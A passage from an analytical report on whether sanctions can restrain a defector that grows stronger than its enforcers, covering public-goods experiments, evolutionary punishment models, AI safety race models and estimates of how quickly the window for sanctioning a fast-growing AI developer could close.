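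Punishment had no clear effect on average inequality. Gächter and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has everything. After ten rounds it averaged 0.22 with punishment and 0.21 without, but with punishment it ranged from 0 to 1 across groups. Some of the most equal groups had cooperated very successfully, while others were equal only because they had destroyed everything they owned.

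Groups that were unequal early on did badly if their members could punish. Those that ended up poorer than the median had a Gini coefficient of 0.27 in the second round, compared with 0.11 in the richer groups. Without punishment, the richer and poorer groups both started at 0.13. Some of the early inequality may have come from first-round fines, so these figures alone don't show that free riding made the groups poorer. But in another version, the experimenters divided the group's wealth equally after every round, and punishment was then associated with higher contributions. They also paid participants differently in that version, so the comparison is less exact.

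Rich free riders sometimes used their wealth to punish people who had contributed more. In the more unequal ten-round groups, members spent an average of 1.52 tokens on punishing people who had contributed a larger share of their wealth than the punisher had, and 1.14 on punishing people who had contributed a smaller share. In the 15-round games, players spent less on punishing higher contributors (0.84 tokens) than lower ones (1.25).

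It is harder to tell whether early free riders stayed ahead, because the main analysis tracks inequality within each group, not each person's position. Without punishment, inequality rose quickly at first and then more slowly. This is consistent with early leaders keeping their lead, but different people could also have taken turns in front. In the poorer groups with punishment, inequality rose, fell sharply around rounds four to seven, and rose again. Gächter and colleagues suggest that members were punishing each other in cycles, so early leaders in these groups probably could not count on staying ahead.

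Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, ran 20 rounds with 72 participants and also let wealth carry over from one round to the next. They made large punishments disproportionately expensive, to imitate the difficulty of punishing someone powerful. Removing 10 tokens cost a punisher about 4, but removing 30 cost 23.5. Three people could remove the same 30 tokens for 11.5 in total by removing 10 each, so group members had a strong reason to punish together. Groups that could punish still ended up no richer than groups that could not.

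The timing of punishment seemed to matter. In some groups, every member who had contributed at least as much as the others punished someone in the first round. Retaliation was more likely to follow soon afterwards in these groups, and groups with early retaliation tended to finish poorer, although the evidence is weak because there were only nine groups. In the other groups, members who lost a larger share of their wealth to fines raised their contributions more in the next round. Gächter and colleagues found that their richer groups punished much less in the first two rounds than the poorer ones, and did more of their punishing near the end.

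This complicates the argument that enforcers should act early, before a defector becomes too strong. Early fines cost less than they would have later, but they could start feuds and destroy wealth that would have grown. The two findings are compatible if enforcers need to act early but with small penalties that others accept as fair. None of these experiments tested that combination directly.

Enforcers might also reduce a free rider's advantage without fining anyone. Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality*, ran the carry-over game with 648 participants and no punishment. In some groups, a tax took half of everyone's wealth after each round and shared it equally. The average Gini coefficient was 0.04 with the tax and 0.13 without it. In groups that started with unequal wealth, average wealth over the game was also higher with the tax, at 704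 tokens compared with 412. In groups that started equal, it was lower, at 365 compared with 545, but the difference was not statistically significant. Taking away much of a free rider's lead therefore did not necessarily make the group poorer. AI companies have no such tax, and a developer that expected to win the race would have little reason to agree to one.

### Student players and real companies

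Most participants in these experiments were university students, and they had little to lose. The largest fine cost its target 24 pence in the 2015 experiment by Bone and colleagues, and 12 pence in the 2016 experiment. A person might accept a loss that small to annoy a partner, but a company facing a billion-dollar fine would consult its lawyers and accountants first. Companies might therefore respond more to penalties than students do, but their retaliation could also be more deliberate and persistent.

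Bone and colleagues discuss another drawback of small fines. A player who cheated a cooperating partner still finished the round ahead, even if the partner was strong and fined them, so anyone who mainly wanted to beat the other player had no reason to stop. Rockenbach and Wolff weakened the incentives in a different way, by paying participants less for each additional token as they grew richer. Someone with ten times as many tokens took home only about twice as much money, so there was less to gain from getting far ahead.

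How players became strong may also matter. Bone and colleagues assigned strength at random and used the neutral names "type 1" and "type 2", so participants may never have thought of themselves as powerful or powerless. States and companies usually know how they compare with their rivals, and they may have spent years trying to get ahead.

The free riders in the game by Gächter and colleagues became stronger by defecting, but only by gaining tokens, and they had at most 15 rounds to do it. They could not hide what they had done, because the other members could see everyone's wealth and contributions. They also could not contest a fine in court, and nobody in the group depended on them for a service.

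## Evolutionary models of punishment with unequal power

Evolutionary models can follow a population for much longer than a laboratory game can. Each individual has a strategy, such as always cooperating, or defecting while punishing other defectors. Strategies that earn more become more common, because their users have more offspring or because others copy them. In some of these models, powerful individuals can escape part of their punishment, a feature that the experiments by Bone, Gächter and their colleagues did not include.

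### Enforcers who break the rules

Eldakar and colleagues varied how unequal individuals were in their power to punish others and escape punishment. When power was very unequal, a selfish and powerful minority kept the majority altruistic. When power was more equal, altruism also survived, but the group as a whole did the punishing. Eldakar and colleagues compare the first outcome to insect colonies with a coercive elite, and the second to human groups that use gossip and coalitions to control their members' behavior.

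A defector profits from meeting cooperators, so it can gain by punishing other defectors, even at some loss to itself, if this leaves more cooperators to exploit. In *Selfish Punishment*, an earlier simulation, altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so the punishers tended to be defectors.

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán (2011) used a model they called the corruption game to study how much privilege such punishers can have before cooperation suffers. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) restate it in a slightly simpler form in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*. Pairs of individuals play a prisoner's dilemma. Each individual either cooperates or defects, and either punishes defectors or leaves them alone, which makes four strategies. An individual loses *c* by punishing someone. A punished defector loses *p*, or *q* if it is also a punisher. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's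 share of the population grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

Corrupt punishers can persist if *p* is greater than *q* + *c*. When two of them meet, each loses *c* by punishing the other and *q* by being punished. An ordinary defector in the same position would lose *p* instead, so it does worse as long as the punishers' privilege, *p* − *q*, is greater than *c*.

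The amount of cooperation that remains depends on *q*. In the simulations by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, two cooperators earn 2 each, a lone defector earns 4 while its victim loses 1, two defectors earn nothing, and punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 0.2. Suppose an ordinary defector loses 10 when punished. If a corrupt punisher loses 9, the equations give a population of about 20 percent corrupt punishers and 80 percent cooperators, with an average payoff of 1.4. If it loses only 2, corrupt punishers make up 63 percent and the average payoff falls to 0.1. If it loses 0.5, everyone becomes a corrupt punisher and loses 0.7 per meeting, which is worse than if everyone defected and nobody punished. ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society*, a report on the original study, describes the same pattern, in which some privilege helps but cooperation breaks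 down when enforcers have too much power.

A leading AI developer could end up in a similar role if it reported smaller companies' safety violations and refused to supply them with its models, while skipping the same tests itself. In the corruption game, this can be better than no enforcement, provided the leader still risks a penalty nearly as large as everyone else's. But the game may understate the harm from the leader's defection, because it assumes all defectors do the same damage, and the most capable developer's carelessness may be the most dangerous.

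To test whether honest punishers could replace corrupt ones, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added a payment of 0.01 from each non-punishing cooperator to any punisher it meets, which might represent a small gain in status or a tax. The payment is only a twentieth of the cost of punishing someone, but it allows honest punishers to take over the population and keep it if *p* and *q* are both greater than 2, which is what a defector gains by cheating a cooperator. When the simulations started with almost everyone corrupt, up to 80 percent of runs ended with honest punishers in control. The share was highest when penalties were harsh and equal. Runs that started with almost everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in corruption or general defection.

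So honest enforcement can survive some inequality. If a powerful defector loses 3 where an ordinary one loses 10, it still earns less by defecting than by cooperating. But if its power grows until it loses only 1.5, it earns 2.5 by defecting against an honest punisher and only 2 by cooperating, and corrupt punishers start to spread. Deterrence depends on whether the penalty on the strongest actor is still larger than its gain from defecting.

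### When the weak have to restrain the strong

Powerful individuals do much of the punishing in the models above. But when a defector outgrows its enforcers, the punishment has to come from actors weaker than the defector.

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a population divided into two classes that play a public goods game together. Contributors fine free riders from the other class but never those from their own. Cooperation can become stable when the two classes punish equally hard, but it suffers when one class punishes less effectively.

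Their equations show why one class's fines, however large, can't make up for small fines from the other. Suppose groups have five members, contributing costs 1 unit, the common fund doubles contributions, and the classes are equally large. Universal cooperation is then stable only if each contributor can fine a free rider from the other class more than 0.3. If members of the weaker class can impose fines of only 0.1, members of the stronger class do better by free riding. Since only contributors punish, the stronger class also stops fining the weaker one, which then has no reason to contribute either. If leading AI developers do not sanction each other and everyone else is too weak to sanction them, the smaller developers may not stay careful for long.

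The weaker side can also simply stop cooperating. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, study this in a repeated game in which each player can pay *c* to give the partner a benefit. A strong player's help is worth (1 + *α*)*b* to a weak partner, but the weak player's help is worth only (1 − *α*)*b* to the strong one, so *α* measures the inequality of power. Players either always defect or reciprocate, which means they start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last move. The model, published in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, uses replicator dynamics too. Reciprocal cooperation is stable only if the chance *w* of meeting the same partner again satisfies

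*w* > *c* / ((1 − *α*)*b*)

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, equal players need at least a 40 percent chance of another round. When *α* is 0.5, the chance must be at least 80 percent. When *α* is 0.6 or above, no chance is high enough, because the strong player gives up 0.4 for help worth no more than 0.4. The weak player can only threaten to withdraw that help, and the strong player would lose little without it. A small country that threatens to stop buying from a large AI company is in much the same position.

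Colnaghi and colleagues also let individuals be strong in some encounters and weak in others, and change their behavior accordingly. They used a Moran process, in which individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that took power into account rarely did better than those that ignored it, but they did do better in the snowdrift game, where two people benefit from a task that either could do alone. When repeated meetings were fairly unlikely, the most successful strategy cooperated with equals and stronger partners but exploited weaker ones. In both games, cooperation became less common as power became more unequal.

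Nobody in this model can impose a fine, so it applies more to boycotts than to regulators. Power in the model means being able to give a partner more than the partner can give back. Colnaghi and colleagues note that other kinds of power may have different effects, which is consistent with the mixed results from laboratory games.

### Slowing down a careless developer

The evolutionary models that deal most directly with AI treat its development as a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced a race between two developers, in which the first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, or they split it if they finish together. Developers advance one step per round if they take precautions (SAFE) and *s* steps if they don't (UNSAFE). Playing SAFE has a cost, but a winner who was always UNSAFE loses everything with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>. The two developers also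 share a small market income in proportion to their speeds.

In the main examples, *W* is 100, *B* is 10,000, the market is worth 4 units per round and the cost of safety is 1. The population consists of 100 developers that race in pairs. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other developer earns and *β* is how strongly payoffs influence the decision. If *β* is 0.01, the chance is 50 percent when both earn the same and 62 percent when the other earns 50 more per round. Developers also occasionally try a random strategy.

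Payoffs are averages per round, so developers earn more by finishing sooner. Ignoring the small market income, two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and earn 50 each per round. If *s* is 1.5, an unsafe developer beats a safe one in about 67 rounds and earns 150 per round, while two unsafe developers earn 75 each. Disaster risk multiplies both unsafe payoffs by 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>. The researchers work out which strategy spreads more easily by adding what each earns against itself to what it earns against the other. Safe developers get 50 + 0, and unsafe ones get (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)(75 + 150). Safe developers have the higher total only when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 78 percent, which is the upper limit of the dilemma. The lower limit is 33 percent, where two unsafe developers earn 50 each, the same as two safe ones.

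Han and colleagues later added a punisher, which always plays SAFE but reacts when its rival plays UNSAFE. From the next round on, it reduces the rival's speed by *s*<sub>β</sub> and its own by *s*<sub>α</sub>. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. If the two cuts are equal and smaller than *s*, the unsafe rival needs

*r* = (*W* − *s*<sub>α</sub>) / (*s* − *s*<sub>α</sub>)

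rounds to finish, and it earns *B*/*r* per round before allowing for disaster. When the prize is large, punishers spread more easily than unsafe developers if

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*)

A preprint of the paper prints the last term as 2*Wr*, but the preceding inequality gives 2*W*/*r*. The table shows the results for *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100. A negative speed means that a developer loses progress.

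| Cut to both speeds | Rival's speed | Punisher's speed | Rounds until the rival wins | Risk above which punishers spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 67 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 72% |
| 1.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 264 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | never | 33% |

Punishment in this table works by delaying the rival. Equal cuts leave the rival half a step per round faster than the punisher, so the rival still wins unless it stops completely. But with a cut of 1.125, the rival takes 264 rounds to reach the prize instead of 67, which reduces the prize's value from 150 to 38 per round. Two punishers that race each other never have to slow down, and still earn 50 each.

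A delay only deters developers that care how soon they win. A company that expects a permanent lead over its rivals may not mind waiting a few more years for it. If developers in the model compared total winnings instead of winnings per round, only a complete stop would deter them.

The punisher's own losses also matter much less than usual. It was going to lose to an unsafe rival anyway, so it gives up only part of its market income, which falls from 1.6 to about 1.3 units per round when it cuts its speed by 0.5. This explains a result Han and colleagues emphasize, that strong punishment reduces unsafe behavior even when it is inefficient, whereas punishers in ordinary social dilemmas need to do much more damage than they suffer. However, a real developer usually has several competitors, and it could fall behind all the others if it slowed itself down to punish one.

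Even when punishers can displace unsafe developers, they do not do so permanently. Once everyone plays SAFE, punishers earn the same as safe developers that never punish, so the population can drift until few punishers remain. Unsafe developers then spread again, and the cycle repeats. This is a mild form of the second-order free-rider problem, because punishers become rare even though nobody gains by leaving the punishing to others.

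Han and colleagues also considered a penalty on income, in which an unsafe developer sometimes gets caught and loses what it earned that round. This made no real difference to these races because the whole market is worth only 4 units per round, while the prize is worth up to 150.

Such penalties work better in long races. The 2019 paper includes races of a million steps, where a prize of 10,000 comes to only 0.01 per round, so developers care mostly about market income. Unsafe developers then become rare if either the chance of getting caught or the risk of disaster is high enough. Developers that start out safe and then copy their rival also do well in long races, but in short races they do no better than developers that always play SAFE. If AI companies believe a decisive prize is only a few years away, fines on their current revenue may therefore have little effect, and restricting their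 speed would matter more.

### Over-regulation

Punishment can also be too effective. At a risk of 10 percent, well below the 33 percent limit, two unsafe developers average 67.5 per round from the prize, while two safe ones average 50. If punishers take over the population anyway, everyone earns about a quarter less than they could have, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

This problem arises when punishers can slow an unsafe rival a lot without slowing themselves much. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.1 steps per round to take 0.8 from its rival. The punisher now moves at 0.9 and the rival at 0.7, so the punisher wins the race and collects the prize. Punishers then spread more easily than unsafe developers at any level of risk, including levels where caution does more harm than good. Equal cuts to both speeds do not cause this problem, because they never bring the threshold below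 33 percent.

The 2019 paper found that the thresholds stay the same if racers share the losses from a disaster, but counting harm to outsiders would reduce the cases of over-regulation. A regulator can also punish without winning the race, so it may have less reason than a rival company to punish harmless behavior.

Rewards avoid over-regulation in the model. A developer can give up *s*<sub>α</sub> of its own speed to make a safe partner faster by *s*<sub>β</sub>. The threshold becomes 1 − (1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(3*s*), which is lower only if the partner gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 0.5 and the partner gains 1, the threshold falls from 78 to 67 percent. Developers that give rewards remain rare because others can accept the help without returning it, but these developers make it easier for safe developers to replace unsafe ones. Han and colleagues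 conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They recommend strong sanctions when it is clear early on that the risk is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

### A leader that can absorb the sanction

Because the speed cuts in this model are constant, a leader or a rich company slows down as much as anyone else. Han and colleagues mention differences between rich and poor teams as a subject for later work.

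The next table is an illustrative calculation that changes their equations slightly to show how much this could matter. The punisher still tries to cut both speeds by 1.125, but its rival has enough lawyers, money or spare computing power to absorb some of the cut to its own speed. As before, *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100.

| Share of the cut the rival absorbs | Rival's speed | Rounds until the rival wins | Risk above which punishers spread |
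| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.375 | 264 | 56% |
| One third | 0.75 | 132 | 67% |
| Two thirds | 1.125 | 89 | 73% |
| All | 1.5 | 67 | 78% |

If the risk of disaster is 60 percent, punishers lose their advantage once the rival absorbs only about 11 percent of the cut. The punisher gives up the same amount in every row but gets a shorter delay in return.

Highly efficient punishment is more fragile. The punisher that gives up 0.1 to take away 0.8 succeeds because it overtakes its rival. If the rival avoids about a quarter of that loss, it stays just ahead and wins the prize, and the threshold for punishers to spread jumps from zero to about 70 percent. A sanction that lets careful developers overtake a careless one can therefore look very effective but stop working if the careless one becomes slightly better at resisting it.

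A defector could also absorb a larger share of the sanction as its lead grows. Suppose a cut of 1.125 loses half its effect once the unsafe developer has completed 50 of the 100 steps. The developer then wins after 184 rounds, and the threshold is 61 percent. Most of the delay comes from the first half of the race, which takes about 130 of those rounds because the sanction still has its full effect.

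No model from 2025 or 2026 appears to let a defector's accumulated gains raise the cost of punishing it. In the models by Mohseni and by Lo and Zhao, humans lose leverage as AI systems become more capable, but neither model includes developers that use the profits from earlier violations to resist a fine. The closest match may be Gächter and colleagues' laboratory game, in which free riders kept their wealth from one round to the next.

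Some recent work on AI races lets progress accumulate but does not include punishment. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed for human participants. Progress carries over from one round to the next, but unsafe choices also increase a company's risk of losing everything at the end, so a defector becomes more vulnerable as it pulls ahead. To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies, some of which depend on what the rival does. They found that competition can favour developers that become unsafe in response to others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, lists related open questions, such as how public scandals change developers' incentives and which regulations best align companies' competitive goals with safety.

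*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models punishment that grows stronger as defectors become more common and weaker as cooperators do, on the assumption that institutions respond to rising crime. This is the opposite of the case in this report, where defectors are the ones who grow stronger. At full strength, punishment takes away everything a defector gains by cheating a cooperator, and the victim receives part of that amount as compensation. In one example, a defector gains 2 by cheating a cooperator, the victim loses 0.6, and two cooperators who meet gain 1 each. If victims receive 80 percent of what the defector loses, the population settles with half its members cooperating and punishment at 44 percent of full strength. If they receive only 20 percent, a population of defectors can persist even under maximum punishment, because the few who cooperate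 lose more than they receive in compensation.

If defectors grew stronger by defecting, punishment might instead weaken as they spread. Reversing the feedback in the equations by Ke and colleagues gives a rough idea of what would happen. In the example with 80 percent compensation, the point where the population had settled, at 50 percent cooperation and 44 percent punishment, becomes a tipping point. Slightly more cooperation or stronger punishment makes both rise until everyone cooperates under full enforcement, while slightly less of either makes both fall until everyone defects and nobody can punish defection.

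## How defectors' growth can close the window for sanctions

If enforcement weakens as defectors grow, as in the reversed version of Ke and colleagues' model, nobody can punish a defector once it passes a certain strength. How soon it gets there depends on its strength today, how fast it gains on the enforcers, and how strong it can become before sanctions do more harm than good. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI company, so the calculations here use assumed numbers and are not forecasts, though they can show which quantities matter most.

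### The closing time

Suppose the defector and the enforcers each grow at a steady rate, and let the growth gap *γ* be the difference between the two rates. If the strength ratio starts at *R*₀, then after *t* years it is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀e<sup>*γt*</sup>

Let *R*∗ be the highest ratio at which a sanction is still affordable. The window closes when *R* reaches *R*∗, which happens after

*t*∗ = ln(*R*∗/*R*₀) / *γ*

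years. If the defector starts with a tenth of the enforcers' strength and they give up when it matches them, *R*₀ is 0.1 and *R*∗ is 1. With a growth gap of 0.2, *R* rises by 22 percent a year and the window closes after 11.5 years. With a growth gap of 1, *R* nearly triples every year and the window closes after 2.3 years.

The contest formula gives one way to work out *R*∗. A successful sanction takes an average of 1 + *R*ᵐ attempts, so it is worth pursuing as long as the benefit makes up for the burden of that many attempts. If the benefit makes up for at most two attempts, *R*∗ is 1 for any *m*. If it makes up for at most ten and *m* = 1, *R*∗ is 9.

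With a growth gap of 0.2, this ninefold increase in *R*∗ extends the window from 11.5 years to 22.5. Halving the growth gap would have extended it slightly more. Each doubling of *R*∗ adds 3.5 years when the gap is 0.2, but only about eight months when it is 1. Enforcers who care more or have larger budgets therefore gain little time against a fast-growing defector unless they also slow its growth.

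A growth gap of 1 is high but not absurd. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at about tenfold a year for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and three- to fourfold for OpenAI. That is a growth gap of about 1 between two companies in the same industry. However, revenue is only one part of strength, and growth this fast can't last for many years.

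### Noticing a defector in time

Enforcers also need time to discover what a defector is doing, agree on a response and carry it out. If this takes *L* years, they have to notice the defector before *R* reaches

*R*∗e<sup>−*γL*</sup>

The table shows the effect of a two-year delay, again with *R*₀ = 0.1 and *R*∗ = 1.

| Growth gap | Window closes after | Highest *R* at which enforcers can start | Time left to notice |
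| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 23.0 years | 0.82 | 21.0 years |
| 0.2 | 11.5 years | 0.67 | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 0.37 | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 0.14 | 4 months |

In the last row, enforcers have to start when the defector has about a seventh of their strength and may not look like much of a threat. If the delay were two and a half years, even starting on the first day would be too late.

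Some evidence about realistic delays comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic cooperated, but it had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

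On the same day, November 5, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this possibility sixteen weeks after July 15. With a growth gap of 1, *R* would have risen by 36 percent in that time. Crossing the threshold would not have broken any rule, and a company that was breaking one would presumably be less helpful to reviewers.

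Public information can also lag behind a developer's real strength. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one sudden jump. The acceleration only became clear once METR's charts included models the company was using internally. A regulator that judges developers by their products may overestimate how much time it has to impose sanctions.

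### How one lapse can become permanent

Sanctions can reduce the growth gap. Suppose they lower the defector's growth rate by *s* while they are in force. If *s* is smaller than *γ*, the defector still gains on the enforcers, but more slowly. With *γ* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3, for example, the window closes after 11.5 years instead of 4.6.

If *s* is larger than *γ*, the outcome depends on whether the defector is below or above *R*∗. Below *R*∗, enforcers can sustain the sanctions, and the defector loses ground. Above it, they can't, so the defector keeps growing and sanctions become even harder to sustain. *R*∗ is then a tipping point, and two defectors that start close together on either side of it will end up in very different positions.

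Suppose *γ* is 0.5, *s* is 0.7 and *R* is 0.8. Under sanctions, *R* falls at a rate of 20 percent a year. If a new government suspends them, *R* reaches 1 in a little over five months, and the next government can no longer bring them back. But if the suspension comes after five years of sanctions, *R* has fallen to 0.29 and the enforcers have almost two and a half years to resume them. Sanctions are therefore most fragile when enforcers have only just managed to impose them.

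A coalition can cross the tipping point even if the defector doesn't grow. If five equally strong governments face a defector with 85 percent of their combined strength, *R* is 0.85. If one government leaves, *R* rises to 1.06 for the other four, and sanctions are no longer worthwhile for them. Each member therefore has to worry whether the others will stay, and a rumour that one is about to leave could end the coalition.

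The change may also be reversible. A sixth government of the same size would reduce an *R* of 1.1 to 0.92 and make sanctions affordable again. The defector could also weaken if it had an accident, lost its investors or ran short of an essential input. The calculation assumes that enforcers compare the cost of a sanction with its immediate benefit. If they foresaw a permanent loss of control, they would accept higher costs near the tipping point, which is part of the case for preventive action.

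### When the window stays open

If the growth gap is zero or negative, *R* never rises and the window never closes. The window can also stay open if the gap is positive but shrinks quickly enough. Suppose the gap starts at 0.5 and then shrinks because rivals copy the defector's methods or its easiest opportunities run out. If it shrinks at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year, the defector's total gain is limited to a factor of e<sup>0.5/0.25</sup>, or about 7.4, so *R* rises from 0.1 to no more than 0.74. At 20 percent a year, *R* still reaches 1, but it takes 12.7 years instead of the 4.6 it would take with a constant gap.

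The defector's strength also stops mattering if it doesn't affect how hard a sanction is to impose. A government that controls the supply of a key input may find it about as easy to cut off a large company as a small one. The time enforcers have then depends little on the defector's size and more on how soon it could replace that input.

A third exception is when stopping a defector becomes more valuable as it grows. A careless company with ten times the computing power might be able to do ten times the damage. Suppose *m* = 1 and each sanction attempt costs 1 unit, so a success costs 1 + *R* units on average, and the benefit of success is 3*R*. At *R* = 0.1, a success would cost the enforcers 1.1 units on average and bring a benefit of only 0.3, so they do nothing. Sanctions become worthwhile only at *R* = 0.5, and they remain so however strong the defector gets.

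If enforcers can spend at most 5 units, they can't sanction a defector once *R* exceeds 4. The window for sanctions then opens after 8 years and closes after 18.4 if the growth gap is 0.2, but opens after 1.6 years and closes after 3.7 if the gap is 1. If strength is more decisive and *m* is 2, the cost of sanctions rises faster than the benefit, and they are worthwhile only between *R* = 0.38 and *R* = 2.6, even with an unlimited budget. So enforcers may reasonably ignore a small defector at first, but they then have only the time between the window's opening and its closing to act.

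### Growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger

The calculations so far assume steady growth rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if growth sped up as an economy got larger. Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world economically without attacking anyone. He leaves aside the possibility of others intervening by force.

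The idea builds on *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), in which Davidson describes how world economic growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families started having fewer children. AI that could replace human workers and researchers might restore it, because an economy could use its output to build more AI.

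Davidson's growth law is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite after 1/(*kY*₀) years, so the law can't hold indefinitely. It can only describe a period of acceleration that ends when some physical limit intervenes.

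If two economies have the same *k* and don't trade, the larger one pulls ahead. Suppose a small defector has a tenth of the enforcers' output, and the enforcers' economy is growing at 5 percent a year. The defector's growth rate is then only 0.5 percent, and *R* falls from 0.1 to about 0.05 in ten years. To gain on the enforcers, the defector has to be growing faster than they are from the start.

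That requires a higher *k*, meaning that the defector turns a given amount of output into more growth. If *a* and *b* are the initial growth rates of the defector and the enforcers, the strength ratio is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀(1 − *bt*) / (1 − *at*)

which rises only if *a* is greater than *b*. Suppose the defector initially grows at 25 percent and the enforcers at 5 percent. Since it starts with a tenth of their output, its *k* has to be 50 times theirs. The table compares this case with a constant growth gap of 0.2, starting from *R*₀ = 0.1 in both.

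| *R* reaches | Constant growth gap | Accelerating growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.5 | 8.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 11.5 years | 3.7 years |

Accelerating growth looks fairly similar to the constant-gap case at first, but its last doubling takes only four months. By then the defector is growing at about 300 percent a year and the enforcers at 6 percent. If enforcers need a year to act, they have to start when *R* is 0.26, compared with 0.82 when the gap is constant. An enforcer that estimates the growth gap once and assumes it will stay the same could miss the deadline by years.

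#### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to the basic argument is that countries trade, and the combined output of countries that trade extensively grows more like that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and, with the same *k*, outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

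The strength ratio *R* = 1 is again a tipping point, this time because of growth rather than the cost of sanctions. Davidson thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly pass it. If the United States' share of world output grew as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Governments have also begun to take an interest in large differences in growth between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could make countries' fortunes diverge as industrialisation did.

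The same reasoning suggests that excluding a small defector from trade could be an effective sanction, since the defector would lose its share of the larger economy's growth. But no country can make everything it needs, so separation would hurt both sides. Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover all the progress made by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print advanced chips, before it could produce more of them. A sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level.

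A country that already had more than half of world output could survive such a break and still outgrow the others. It might use this to negotiate a trade agreement that kept its advantage, or it might gradually reduce its dependence on them. Once economies were doubling every year or faster, the temporary loss might also seem small. A country with less than half could not expect to outgrow the others after a break, so it would fear exclusion much more.

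#### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Countries behind the frontier can copy technologies that the leading country had to discover. Davidson cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing time, made similar systems easier to build.

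A leader that sells its technology makes copying even easier. American AI companies could earn enormous sums by using their models to advise workers in German factories, for example, but the resulting robots would be in Germany. Stopping such sales would make the leading country poorer in the short run, and competing companies would resist. Davidson tentatively concludes that one country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, perhaps by a group of allies or after a small group had seized power.

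Copying may help rivals less if AI has greatly sped up the leader's research. If the leader makes a year's progress in a week, a rival that needs six months to reverse-engineer a new product will end up with an obsolete one. Rivals with similar AI could also copy faster, so how much copying helps depends largely on how far behind their AI is. A defector that kept its best models for itself would slow copying but would also give up much of the income that made it strong.

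Outgrowing others as a bloc also sets a precedent that could be used against the bloc's own members. If 51 of 100 equal economies formed a bloc to outgrow the other 49, 26 of them could later do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of this might keep countries from joining, although Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. A coalition of enforcers might similarly need to reassure its members that it won't turn on them once it has dealt with the defector.

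#### A company instead of a country

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might protect by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government depend on its services. It would then need to acquire more than half the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before a rival caught up.

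This capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. But if the company started with $1 trillion and its robots and factories could double themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human-level general ability, so the same growth would take nine years. In a later note, Davidson considered faster doubling more plausible if AI first improved itself far beyond that level. The essay still judges the scenario unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene while the company was building its industry.

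### Whether skipping safety measures brings growth

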